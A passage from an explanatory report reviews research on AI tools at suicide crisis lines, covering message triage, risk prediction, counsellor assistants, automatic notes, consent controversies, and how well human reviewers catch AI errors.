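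A threshold chosen on such data is likely to be too low for live messages, where crises are much rarer. However, the published figures for live use don't fit a threshold of 0.01. The median score of the non-crisis messages was 0.019, so that threshold would have flagged more than half of them, but the system flagged only about 3 per cent of the non-crisis messages that passed the filter. Either the threshold or the scores in live use must have differed from those reported. The specialists' workload can still be calculated from the number of messages flagged and the number of those that were crises.

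### A month of live messages

In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages. Of these, 9,795 passed the filter, including 529 crisis messages. The regression's sensitivity was 0.975, so it flagged about 529 × 0.975 = 516 of the crisis messages. Its precision was 0.66, so the specialists received about 516/0.66 = 782 flagged messages, or 25 a day.

| | Messages in the month | Messages per day | Crises in the month |
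|---|---|---|---|
| Sent by patients | 102,471 | 3,305 | 533 |
| Passed the word filter | 9,795 | 316 | 529 |
| Flagged for a specialist | about 782 | 25 | about 516 |

The specialists read fewer than one message in a hundred, and two out of three of those were real crises. The known errors were about 266 false alarms and 17 misses, four at the filter and 13 at the regression. The staff counted each miss as equal to 20 false alarms, which gives a weighted total of 266 + 20 × 17 = 606. Sending the specialists everything that passed the filter would have avoided 13 misses but added 9,000 false alarms, for a total of 9,346. The system is clearly useful if these counts are right.

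Performance was much better in live use than in the earlier test, with the *area under the curve* (AUC) rising from 0.82 to 0.98. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen crisis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crisis, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Swaminathan and colleagues think the test was harder because many of its non-crises came from patients who were about to have a crisis. One such message included the words "I sense a danger", whereas many live messages only thank someone or ask about an appointment.

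This is a reasonable explanation, but their check on it is puzzling. They removed non-crises from the live data at random until the share of crises matched that in the test data, and the AUC fell to 0.82. Random removal should leave the AUC almost unchanged, because it doesn't make the remaining messages harder to classify. The procedure probably also changed which kinds of message remained.

### Waiting times and undetected crises

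Before the system was introduced, the average response time was more than 9 hours. In October 2022, the median time from a patient sending a message to a specialist reviewing it was between 8 and 13 minutes, depending on the day. The specialist's review took a minute or less. Most of the remaining time was taken by the software collecting and posting the message. The program ran every ten minutes, so running it more often would shorten the wait further.

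The size of the improvement is uncertain. The 9-hour figure comes from an internal analysis and is an average, while the later figure is a median. If nine messages in ten wait one hour and the tenth waits 81 hours, the average wait is 9 hours but the median is one hour. The later figure also covers only flagged messages, so it leaves out the crises that the system missed. There was no comparison group, such as patients whose messages went through the old process during the same month, so changes in staffing or working habits could have contributed. The system very probably sped up the review of the messages it flagged, since specialists saw them within minutes, but these figures don't establish that waits fell by a factor of fifty.

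The sensitivity figure is less certain. The researchers counted an unflagged message as a non-crisis unless staff had reported it to the crisis team through the usual channels. Company policy requires staff to report every crisis, but busy people can overlook one, which was part of the reason for building the system. If only one in a thousand of the unflagged messages was an unreported crisis, the system missed about 100 more crises than the researchers counted, and its sensitivity was about 81 per cent.

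A random sample of unflagged messages would have tested this. If one in a thousand is a crisis, reading 3,000 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. That is less than one day's messages, and most are short. The sample would also improve the retraining data. Specialists press the buttons only on flagged messages, so their verdicts can identify the model's false alarms but not the crises it missed.

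The paper also gives two counts of the crises that the filter missed. A table gives 28, but the text describes only four, with phrases such as "tired of being alive" that weren't on the filter's list. The filter's published sensitivity of 99.3 per cent uses the lower count. By that count, the whole system caught 516 of 533 known crises, or 97 per cent. If the filter missed 28, the system caught 516 of 557, or 93 per cent. The difference matters because changing the regression's threshold couldn't have caught messages that never reached it.

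Swaminathan and colleagues didn't measure what happened to the patients, and left hospital admissions and emergency visits to later research. Shorter waits alone don't show that the system prevented harm, because a quick review is valuable only if the specialist can then reach the patient and offer effective help.

### Telling imminent from general risk

Even after a system has found the people who mention suicide, a crisis line may have too many of them to answer at once. In *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025) tried to identify those who might attempt suicide within hours or days. They used 3,309 chats involving suicidal thoughts from Sahar, an Israeli line staffed by trained volunteers. Of these chats, 312 involved imminent risk. The model was again a logistic regression, but its inputs were counts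 of phrases in categories such as loneliness, tolerance of pain, and having a specific plan, which came largely from psychological theories.

The model's AUC was 0.688, its precision was 46.7 per cent and its sensitivity was 49.2 per cent. At these rates, across all 3,309 chats, it would find about 154 of the people at imminent risk, miss 158 and raise about 175 false alarms. Random flagging would have a precision of only 9 per cent, so the model did pick up real differences between chats. But a crisis line that used it to decide who could wait would leave about half of the most urgent cases waiting.

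Sahar's task is much harder than Cerebral's, mainly because both of the groups it has to separate talk about suicide. Cerebral's Crisis Message Detector-1 has to tell a suicidal message from a request to move an appointment, and the vocabulary alone is often enough to do that. At Sahar, some familiar warning signs, such as depression and emotional pain, were more typical of people at general risk than of the higher-risk group. In an earlier study, *Predicting suicide risk in real‐time crisis hotline chats* (Grimland, 2024), the same team worked on an easier problem, classifying 17,654 chats as suicidal or not.

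The label is also less direct, because it records what staff did, which may not match the danger the person was in. A chat counted as imminent if the volunteer and a supervisor decided to involve the police or the child protection bureau. If someone attempted suicide an hour after a chat that staff had not escalated, the chat would still count as general risk. The strongest predictor was talk of a specific plan, but such talk normally leads the volunteer to consult the supervisor, so the model may partly have learned the line's own rules for escalation.

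Experts don't always agree with the volunteers either. Three psychologists relabelled 600 chats, 200 each from the non-suicidal, general and imminent groups, without seeing the original labels. Their agreement with the volunteers was 0.73 by Cohen's kappa. With three equal groups, chance agreement is one third, so this kappa means they chose the same label as the volunteers for about 82 per cent of the chats.

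The method probably explains some of the weakness. Counting phrases loses their order and much of their context, so a message about an attempt last year can look much like a message about one under way. Newer models handle context far better, but most of the recent studies with better scores also used easier tasks.

Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, compared suicidal people who contacted Crisis Text Line and had no plan, means or timeframe with those for whom staff called the emergency services. This leaves out the people in between, such as those with a plan but no timeframe, who are the hardest to classify. The model's precision, averaged over all possible thresholds, was about 0.52 after a quarter of the conversation and 0.62 at the end. These figures are hard to judge because the share of emergency cases in the test data is given as 9 per cent in the text, but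 the graph of results shows a chance level of 22 per cent. A quarter of the conversation was typically 28 messages, and by then the person has already reached a counsellor. The model therefore couldn't order the queue, but it might help the counsellor during the conversation by alerting a supervisor sooner.

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) reports that a language model reading English translations of call transcripts achieved an AUC of 0.93 and identified 88.9 per cent of the high-risk calls. Operators on such lines assess risk by asking set questions, and the study based its labels on those assessments, so the transcripts probably included the answers that determined the labels. A model like this could check an operator's assessment after a call, but callers who are still waiting have not yet been asked those questions.

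A model with a high AUC can also miss many higher-risk conversations. Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk among text-based crisis counseling*, trained a neural network on conversations from SafeUT, a text line in the western United States. It had an AUC of 0.90, but at the threshold they used it found only 62 per cent of the higher-risk conversations, with a precision of 60 per cent. A simpler model based on word counts had nearly the same AUC, 0.88, but found only 40 per cent. With a lower threshold, both models would have found more of these conversations but also raised more false alarms. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a line that wants to use such a model has to ask its staff the question that Cerebral asked.

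Broadbent and colleagues then had four people reread the conversations on which the network and the counsellors disagreed. They judged 15 of the network's 32 supposed misses to be lower risk, and found talk of suicide in 20 of its 33 supposed false alarms. The counsellors' labels evidently contain errors, which is unsurprising when people fill them in between urgent conversations. But rereading only the disagreements can make a model look better than it is. If the counsellor and the network both missed a danger, the conversation was counted as correct and nobody reread it. The psychologists who checked Sahar's labels avoided this problem by reviewing a random sample from each group, including chats that the volunteers had marked as non-suicidal.

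## Supporting a crisis counsellor during a conversation

Once a texter reaches the front of the queue, a counsellor has to find out what is wrong and how much danger the texter is in, usually while talking to at least one other person. *Mixed-Initiative Real-Time Topic Modeling & Visualization for Crisis Counseling* (Dinakar, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes Fathom, a prototype built to help Crisis Text Line's counsellors do this. The researchers began by watching two counsellors at work, for two hours each on three days.

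The counsellor chose a texter from the waiting list and read the notes on their last three conversations, if there were any. The counsellor then assessed the risk, identified the texter's main problems and emotional state, and worked out practical steps for getting through the crisis. An overloaded counsellor could hand a texter over to a colleague, who had to read the notes, and sometimes the whole transcript, before continuing the conversation. If the notes lacked detail, a returning texter might have to explain everything again.

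Writing those notes took 38 per cent of the counsellors' time, while other texters waited for replies. Counsellors also filled in a report after each conversation, but those interviewed never read the old reports when a texter came back. The 38 per cent is a rough figure, based on only about 12 hours of observation, but if it is close, software that halved the note-taking would free almost a fifth of each shift. Staff time is still scarce. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026), 71 per cent of the 988 centres that answered a federal survey reported staffing problems.

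### How Fathom summarised a conversation

Fathom uses a *topic model*, which treats a conversation as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with different probabilities. In a topic about family, for example, "mum" is much more likely than "rent". The standard method, *latent Dirichlet allocation*, finds topics without labels by looking for words that often appear in the same conversations. Some of these topics, such as a cluster of greetings, may be useless to a counsellor, so Dinakar and colleagues had psychologists work with the model in two stages.

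In the first stage, the psychologists tried to write sentences from the words in each topic, adding as few other words as possible. They then checked whether colleagues agreed that the words expressed a single idea. The team labelled every conversation with the topics that passed. In the second stage, it trained a version of the model in which each topic had to match one of these labels, and kept the version that best predicted the words in conversations not used for training.

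The data were 8,106 conversations from Crisis Text Line's first six months. An earlier paper on the project, *Real-time Topic Models for Crisis Counseling* (Dinakar, Chaney and colleagues, 2014), adds that the team hand-coded a random 500 conversations to draw up a first list of issues. One passage in that paper gives the total as 18,712 conversations from 8,106 callers, so the true number is uncertain. This arrangement uses little of the experts' time because one judgement about a topic affects the labels of every conversation in which the topic appears, but a bad judgement therefore affects all of those labels too.

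When a new message arrives, Fathom adds up how much each word contributes to each topic. Suppose a texter writes "Mum shouting again, can't cope", and three of the words carry these invented weights:

| Word | Involving family | Feeling overwhelmed | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| mum | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| shouting | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| cope | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The topic of family gets 47 per cent of the total, and feeling overwhelmed gets 37 per cent. The counsellor sets the threshold for showing a topic. A threshold of 40 per cent would show only family, while 30 per cent would show both.

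The counsellor sees the results in charts that update with every message. One lists the topics in order of size, and another shows them as slices of a ring. Two line graphs trace each topic through the conversation, one message by message and the other cumulatively. A scatter plot has a row for each topic, with a dot for every message in which that topic was prominent. Clicking a dot scrolls the transcript to that message, so a counsellor who sees two dots for self-injury can read what the texter wrote instead of relying on the chart.

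### What seven counsellors preferred

Seven people with crisis-counselling training compared Fathom with a similar screen that had the transcript but no charts. They read six stored stories on each screen and imagined that a colleague had just handed the conversations over to them.

| Task | Preferred the plain transcript | Preferred Fathom |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | 5 | 2 |
| List the issues and emotional state | 1 | 6 |
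| Develop an action plan | 4 | 3 |
| Summarise a repeat caller's history | 0 | 7 |

The participants explained that they judge risk by the tone and intensity of a texter's answers to questions about risk, as well as by the topics discussed. Three wanted Fathom to display suicide risk prominently, however little of the conversation it took up. A basic difficulty with the charts is that they show how much a texter talks about something, not how serious it is. If one message in fifty mentions a stockpile of pills, the topic makes up about 2 per cent of the conversation.

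With only seven participants, most of these votes could be due to chance. If nobody had a preference, all seven would choose the same screen in 1.6 per cent of tests, and they would split five to two or more unevenly in 45 per cent. Only the vote on repeat callers is clearly more than luck, although the participants' reasons make the vote on risk more believable than the count alone does.

In a second part, each participant chatted with a member of the research team who played a texter. Participants rated the charts 4 out of 5 on average for help with notes. This kind of test is a good way to find out whether a design makes sense to its intended users, and it exposed the problem with risk before any real texter was involved. But the researchers didn't time the note-taking or check whether a counsellor who relied on the charts would miss something that a reader of the transcript would catch.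 They could have measured both by timing a handover and then asking the counsellor what the texter had said.

### Suggested replies

Fathom summarises what a texter has written, and later tools also suggest replies. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, tested one called HAILEY with 300 users of TalkLife, an online peer-support site. A supporter drafts a reply and can then ask for help. HAILEY might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!", or adding a question at the end. The supporter can accept the change with a click, edit it or ignore it.

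All participants had brief training in empathy and then wrote replies to ten existing posts. A randomly chosen group could use HAILEY. Scored by a model for empathy from 0 to 6, this group's replies averaged 1.77, against 1.48 for the others, an increase that Sharma and colleagues report as 19.6 per cent. Other TalkLife users judged the assisted reply more empathic in 47 per cent of comparisons and the unassisted one in 37 per cent, and rated the two equal in the rest. The gain was larger among participants who said they found it hard to write replies.

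The experiment was well designed, but it did not test whether the tool helps people in distress. For safety, the researchers ran it outside the TalkLife platform and left out posts about suicide and self-harm. The people who wrote the posts never rated the replies, so the scores measure how much empathy a reply expresses, not whether its recipient felt understood.

Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*, studied a tool for counsellors in live conversations at 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. The tool converts the recent messages into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares the embedding with those from 3,816 past chats that help-seekers had rated well, and shows how counsellors replied in the five most similar situations.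 The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that counsellors would put the suggestions into their own words.

The researchers randomly assigned 48 counsellors to work with or without the tool and asked them after each shift how well they had handled difficult situations. The average rating was 7.5 out of 10 with the tool and 7.9 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The team had planned for 74 participants, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

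It could also have missed one because counsellors seldom used the tool as intended. Of 180 requests for suggestions, 28 came at the very beginning or end of a chat. Another 88 were badly timed, for example because the counsellor had already replied or the help-seeker was still writing. That left 64, fewer than one per questionnaire this group completed. The researchers judged that the tool had offered something usable in 53 of these, and the counsellors used all or part of it in 36. The suggestions were apparently decent, but a counsellor in a difficult conversation has to remember the tool at the right moment and then read several old chats.

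Language models write a reply for the conversation at hand, which removes some of that work. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied a "copilot" that an Indian helpline introduced on WhatsApp in March 2025. A counsellor can ask for a draft at any point and send it, edit it or discard it. Of 56 counsellors who answered a survey, 98 per cent found the copilot helpful and 79 per cent said it reduced their stress. Some said it had caught details they had missed, such as the absence of a client's husband. These figures probably overstate the tool's benefits, because the survey went only to people who had used it for at least a month and so excluded anyone who gave up sooner.

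The researchers also examined 94,209 messages from the first seven months. Counsellors had substantially rewritten the draft in 27,778 of them, or 29 per cent. Most of the rest seem to have gone out with little or no change, although some may be drafts that counsellors rejected. Counsellors may leave a draft unchanged because it is good, or because they are tired and have stopped reading closely, which is a form of automation bias. Message counts can't show which reason applies.

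When counsellors rewrote a draft, they most often removed a question. They removed expressions of empathy from a third of the edited messages and added them to only 7 per cent. In HAILEY's test, replies scored higher for expressing more empathy, so many of these edits would have lowered the score. The counsellors presumably had good reason to make them, since many complained that the copilot was repetitive or sounded robotic, and stock phrases of sympathy soon sound insincere when they appear in every message.

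Respondents disagreed most about the most dangerous conversations. About 20 per cent said the copilot helped most in cases of suicide and self-injury, while 14 per cent said it helped least in these cases. Only 45 per cent of respondents with less than six months' experience thought it helped keep clients safe, compared with at least 75 per cent in every more experienced group. One new counsellor preferred to concentrate on a high-risk client instead of waiting for a draft. An experienced counsellor who often handled three chats at once valued the extra safety checks the copilot suggested.

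Seventy per cent of respondents said the copilot had improved their skills, but 11 of the 20 counsellors interviewed raised concerns about losing skills, and one feared being unprepared for telephone calls. Pham and colleagues did not test anyone's unaided ability. They also didn't measure how clients fared, though they cite earlier work at the same helpline in which the copilot improved counselling on 23 measures of quality. Natarajan and colleagues judge software that assists a human decision-maker by whether the people served do better, and neither the Dutch nor the Indian study shows whether they do.

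### Automatic notes

Language models can now write the notes that took so much of the counsellors' time in 2015. Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* describes a test of this in Aselo, the organisation's contact-centre software for helplines. With one click, the counsellor gets a three-paragraph summary to edit and save. Counsellors rated about 60 per cent of the summaries, and called 81 per cent of those "very accurate". When they marked one as inaccurate, it was usually because the conversation had been too short to fill three paragraphs.

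Tech Matters reports a small but statistically significant difference in paperwork time. Chats with an AI summary were more likely to have under 30 seconds of paperwork afterwards and less likely to have between 2 and 60 minutes. Tech Matters doesn't report assigning the tool at random, so counsellors may have used it more on conversations that were easy to write up. Thirty seconds is also very little time to check a three-paragraph summary against a long conversation. An error in the notes can matter a lot at a handover, because the next counsellor may read nothing else.

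Tech Matters had expected counsellors to most want help choosing categories for each conversation, since one helpline's list has 163 of them. At two of three helplines, a model did this better than always picking the three most common categories. But counsellors said the long list didn't overwhelm them, because they mostly used a few familiar entries. They struggled instead to remember how similar categories differed. Tech Matters paused the work on automatic categories and went back to redesigning the lists with the helplines. This was a sensible decision, which might have come later if the model had been more accurate.

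Saving time on paperwork is different from shortening conversations. In *As 988 transformed crisis care, counselors balanced new rules with professional judgment* (Schoenherr, 2026), the researcher Theresa Anasti describes how crisis workers in Missouri adapted standard rules to callers' needs, sometimes going over the recommended call length. A helpline that judged an assistant by conversations per hour would count these longer calls as a failure.

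### Practising on simulated callers

Software can also help counsellors practise before they meet a real texter, while mistakes do no harm. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) had 94 novices chat with patients played by a language model. Experienced counsellors had written the patients' backgrounds and instructions for the model's behaviour, such as resisting advice and being slow to open up. Each novice had a 10-minute baseline chat, a 20-minute practice session and a final 10-minute chat. During practice, a second model trained on experts' comments also gave a randomly chosen half of the novices feedback on what each reply did well and how to improve it.

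The novices who got feedback became better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said, by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Those who only practised did not improve on either, and their empathy fell by half a standard deviation. Louie and colleagues think the simulated patients caused this. The patients were sceptical of advice, and both groups gave bad advice less often by the end. But the patients reacted in much the same way whether or not the novice showed empathy, so novices without feedback had no reason to keep showing it. A simulator that is realistic in only some respects can therefore teach bad habits.

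The result supports adding feedback to simulated practice. It doesn't show that the simulator is better than ordinary role-play, because every participant used it. Models scored the conversations, with only moderate accuracy on some skills, and the session lasted 75 minutes. The researchers avoided simulating suicidal patients to protect the participants, so the study leaves out the conversations that crisis counsellors most need to practise. Lyssn's *The Use of Voice-Based AI in 988 Crisis Counseling*, a trial registration, describes a test of AI feedback on call-takers' assessment of suicide risk. The trial is listed as enrolling.

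Emergency services already train staff in this way. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) describes a system with 57 incident types and 100 combinations of caller traits, such as age, emotional state and command of English. Trainees answer on the same kind of telephone equipment they will use at work. The software checks whether they followed the agency's procedures, and staff compare its assessments with the recordings before the trainers receive those assessments.

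### What the person in crisis agreed to

Unlike simulated callers, real callers can be harmed by an experiment and can object to the use of their words. Two cases show how easily an organisation can lose their trust.

In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the peer-support service Koko, announced on Twitter that it had used the language model GPT-3 to help support about 4,000 people. Supporters could have it draft a reply, which they then sent or edited. The announcement caused an outcry. Neville (2025) complains in *When Help Isn't Fully Human* that Koko rewrote messages to people seeking help without their informed consent. Morris said that nobody had been chatting with GPT-3 unknowingly, that the feature was optional and that everyone knew about it. He also reported that recipients had rated the assisted messages more highly than messages written by people alone, but Koko soon withdrew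 the feature.

The two sides disagree partly about whose consent matters. A supporter's choice to use a drafting tool doesn't mean the recipient has consented to receive its drafts. Knowing that a feature exists is also not the same as agreeing to take part in a test of it. Good ratings don't settle the matter, since people rated the messages and not the practice of drafting them with a tool. Sharma and colleagues' experiment avoided the problem because no one seeking help received the replies.

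In the other case, reporters revealed in 2022 that Crisis Text Line had shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai, a company it had spun off to make customer-service software. According to Neville, the charity did not sell the data, but planned to use a share of the company's profits to pay for its free service. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US watchdog, condemned the arrangement as a violation of public trust, and Crisis Text Line quickly ended it.

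The charity's defence has some merit, since a crisis line needs money and removing names reduces the risk to texters. The stronger objection is to how the conversations are used. Many people would probably agree, if asked, to let the charity train its queue-sorting model on their conversations to help later texters, but few would expect those conversations to help a company handle complaints about late deliveries. Neville adds that people in crisis may be unable to read or understand terms of service, so a clause permitting such use is weak evidence that they agreed.

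Tech Matters took more care in its work on summaries. It included only helplines that had opted in, removed identifying details before its experiments, and arranged for the model's provider not to keep any of the conversations. However, the helplines made the choice to opt in, and whether callers knew about it depends on what each helpline told them.

Telling people that a crisis service uses automation could deter some of them. Neville cites an Australian survey in which about half the respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis service if they knew it relied on automation. But some clients already suspect AI when there is none. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, studied 75,777 chats at the Indian helpline in which counsellors had no AI assistance. Clients suspected AI in 0.8 per cent of the chats in June 2024 and in 2.6 per cent by March 2025. Of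 the 1,157 clients who suspected AI, 250 said they wanted a human and two said they wanted an AI.

Most counsellors responded with reassurance, such as "I assure you; this is not ai!", and more than half of the clients they reassured became less suspicious. That answer was true in those chats, but it would be at best misleading from a counsellor who had just sent a machine's draft unchanged. A helpline that uses drafts could say so in its automated opening message and let people decline. This would take little effort and let counsellors answer honestly when asked.

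Even a clear policy can't cover tools that the helpline doesn't know about. Some Crisis Text Line volunteers told Neville that they consult ChatGPT on their own initiative, and one described pasting in parts of real conversations to get ideas for a reply. Those volunteers were trying to help, but the texters' words went to another company without the consent of the texters or the charity.

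## Testing whether a human reviewer catches the system's errors

Counsellors at the Indian helpline substantially rewrote 29 per cent of the copilot's drafts, but that figure doesn't show whether they rewrote the bad ones. A reviewer can let a wrong output through, and can also replace a right one with something worse. To find out whether review helps, an organisation needs to score the system alone, the person alone, and the person reviewing the system's output on a set of cases with known answers. It should also count the errors the reviewer fixed and the correct outputs the reviewer spoiled.

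Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. A reviewer fixes 40 per cent of its errors but overturns 5 per cent of its correct decisions. The review corrects 40 decisions and spoils 45, leaving 895 right. The reviewer has some skill, since someone who overturned 85 decisions at random would fix only eight or nine errors on average. But correct decisions outnumber errors nine to one, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides can outnumber the corrections. A manager who counted only overrides would see 85 and might conclude that the oversight works.

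In general, let *a* be the system's accuracy, *r* the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes, and *s* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review raises accuracy when

*r*(1 − *a*) > *sa*

or equivalently when *r*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The table applies this to a reviewer who fixes 40 per cent of errors.

| System's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors fixed | Share of correct decisions the reviewer can spoil and still break even |
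|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 160 | 26.7% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

So review gets harder to justify on accuracy alone as the system improves. But some mistakes are usually worse than others. In the example, review is worth having if an average repaired error matters at least an eighth more than an average spoiled decision, which is plausible if the reviewer mostly reverses wrongful refusals. The reviewer's score without the system also matters, because if they would get 930 cases right alone, the organisation should drop the system and keep the reviewer.

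Only 100 of the thousand cases contain errors, so the test is smaller than it sounds. By the usual calculation, the net loss of five decisions has a margin of error of about 16 either way, so testers can't tell whether this reviewer makes the results slightly worse or slightly better. They can add more cases that the system got wrong and reweight the results, but a reviewer who sees an error in every second case will probably check more carefully than one who sees an error in every tenth. Mixing a few cases with known answers into the ordinary queue takes longer but gives a more realistic result.

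### Experiments with people and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that reported scores for people alone, the system alone, and the two together. They measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, people working with a system did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the system alone by 0.23. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, so the results are directly relevant to human review.

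The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the system was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the system was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with using the system alone.

In one team's experiments, people working with a system were more accurate than the system alone on one task and less accurate on another, although both tasks used the same screen, the same pool of participants and a system that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the system. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with it. For every 1,000 birds, they must have fixed at least 170 of the system's 270 errors. For every 1,000 hotel reviews, they must have spoiled at least 40 correct answers,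 but the full counts can't be worked out from accuracy alone. A reviewer who fixes 20 errors and spoils 60 correct answers ends up with the same accuracy as one who fixes 120 and spoils 160, but the second catches six times as many errors and might become useful with better guidance on when to leave the output alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system. This is plausible, though they didn't test it. If it is true, it is a problem for human oversight, since organisations often adopt a system because it does better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct it.

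*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to its studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to hope that the loss was disappearing. But an update in October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a loss again. It covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

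The update's second figure rests on 171 of its 1,955 comparisons. The rest, more than nine in ten, come from experiments that never measured the AI alone, so they can't show whether the person improved on the machine. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The agreement with the 2024 result is still hard to dismiss, since the two analyses share almost no studies.

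The average may understate what reviewers could learn to do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. A typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether each answer was right. Only ten studies gave such feedback. When people got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's output, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30, though the margin of error included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31.

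None of the studies varied only the feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result. Still, people plausibly can't learn when to distrust a system if they never find out when it was wrong. Explanations also call for caution. In the 2026 update, AI help improved people's performance more, compared with working alone, when it came with explanations. But if the AI is better than they are, they could improve simply by agreeing with it more often, including when it is wrong.

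### Overseers of discriminatory recommendations

A system's advice can be accurate on average and still discriminate. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct for such discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 staff from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. The staff earned more if an applicant they chose had done well at the sums or repaid more.

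Some of the professionals decided without recommendations. Others saw recommendations from a "generic" system, which used gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored both characteristics.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system, which discriminated, as the fair one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when a system's overall grades favoured one applicant by two points, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The advice still affected their choices. Without a system, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic one they discriminated against women. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality.

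Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is good. Following either system completely would have earned most participants significantly more than their own choices did. The researchers had told the professionals that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether overseers can detect a hidden bias. It shows that they may not correct a known bias when following the advice pays better and nobody has told them when to override it. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on overriding the system. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the research, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

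### Judges and police officers

Testing reviewers in real courts is harder because the correct answer in many cases is never known. A judge who releases a defendant may later learn that the person failed to appear for trial. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody can find out what would have happened. Researchers therefore mostly study which recommendations judges override and for whom.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews evidence that judges in several parts of the United States who received risk scores often overrode recommendations to release people before trial. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites a study of Kentucky bail decisions, which found that the racial gap widened because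 judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

An override of this kind isn't always an error, since the judge may know something the score leaves out, or the score itself may be biased. But the pattern is a reason not to treat overrides as a safeguard in themselves, because a reviewer's discretion can introduce a bias that the recommendation didn't have.

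Paperwork errors have provided something closer to a test with known answers. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study from Maryland, where human errors had produced incorrect sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations mistakenly set too high, but were more likely to go along with those mistakenly set too low for violent offences. A single figure for errors caught would not have shown this difference.

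Researchers can check police officers' judgements of face-recognition matches, because a match can later prove right or wrong. Green cites a study of live face recognition in London in which officers judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

### The screeners in Allegheny County

The best-known case in favour of human review comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each case from 1 to 20 by the risk that a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the score for removal reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

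The county later found that a technical fault had been feeding the tool wrong inputs, often zeros where the records held something else. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the call workers had seen and the decisions they had made up to the end of 2017. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the call workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The call workers had evidently noticed signs of danger that the displayed score did not reflect.

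Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of cases labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those wrongly given that label. The need for a supervisor's approval and the fear of leaving a child in danger may be part of the reason.

This evidence has an advantage over laboratory studies because trained staff were making real decisions and didn't know they would be tested. But the recalculated score is a better prediction rather than a known answer, and most of the errors in the scores were small. The study shows that workers didn't follow the tool blindly, but it can't show how many correct recommendations they overrode.

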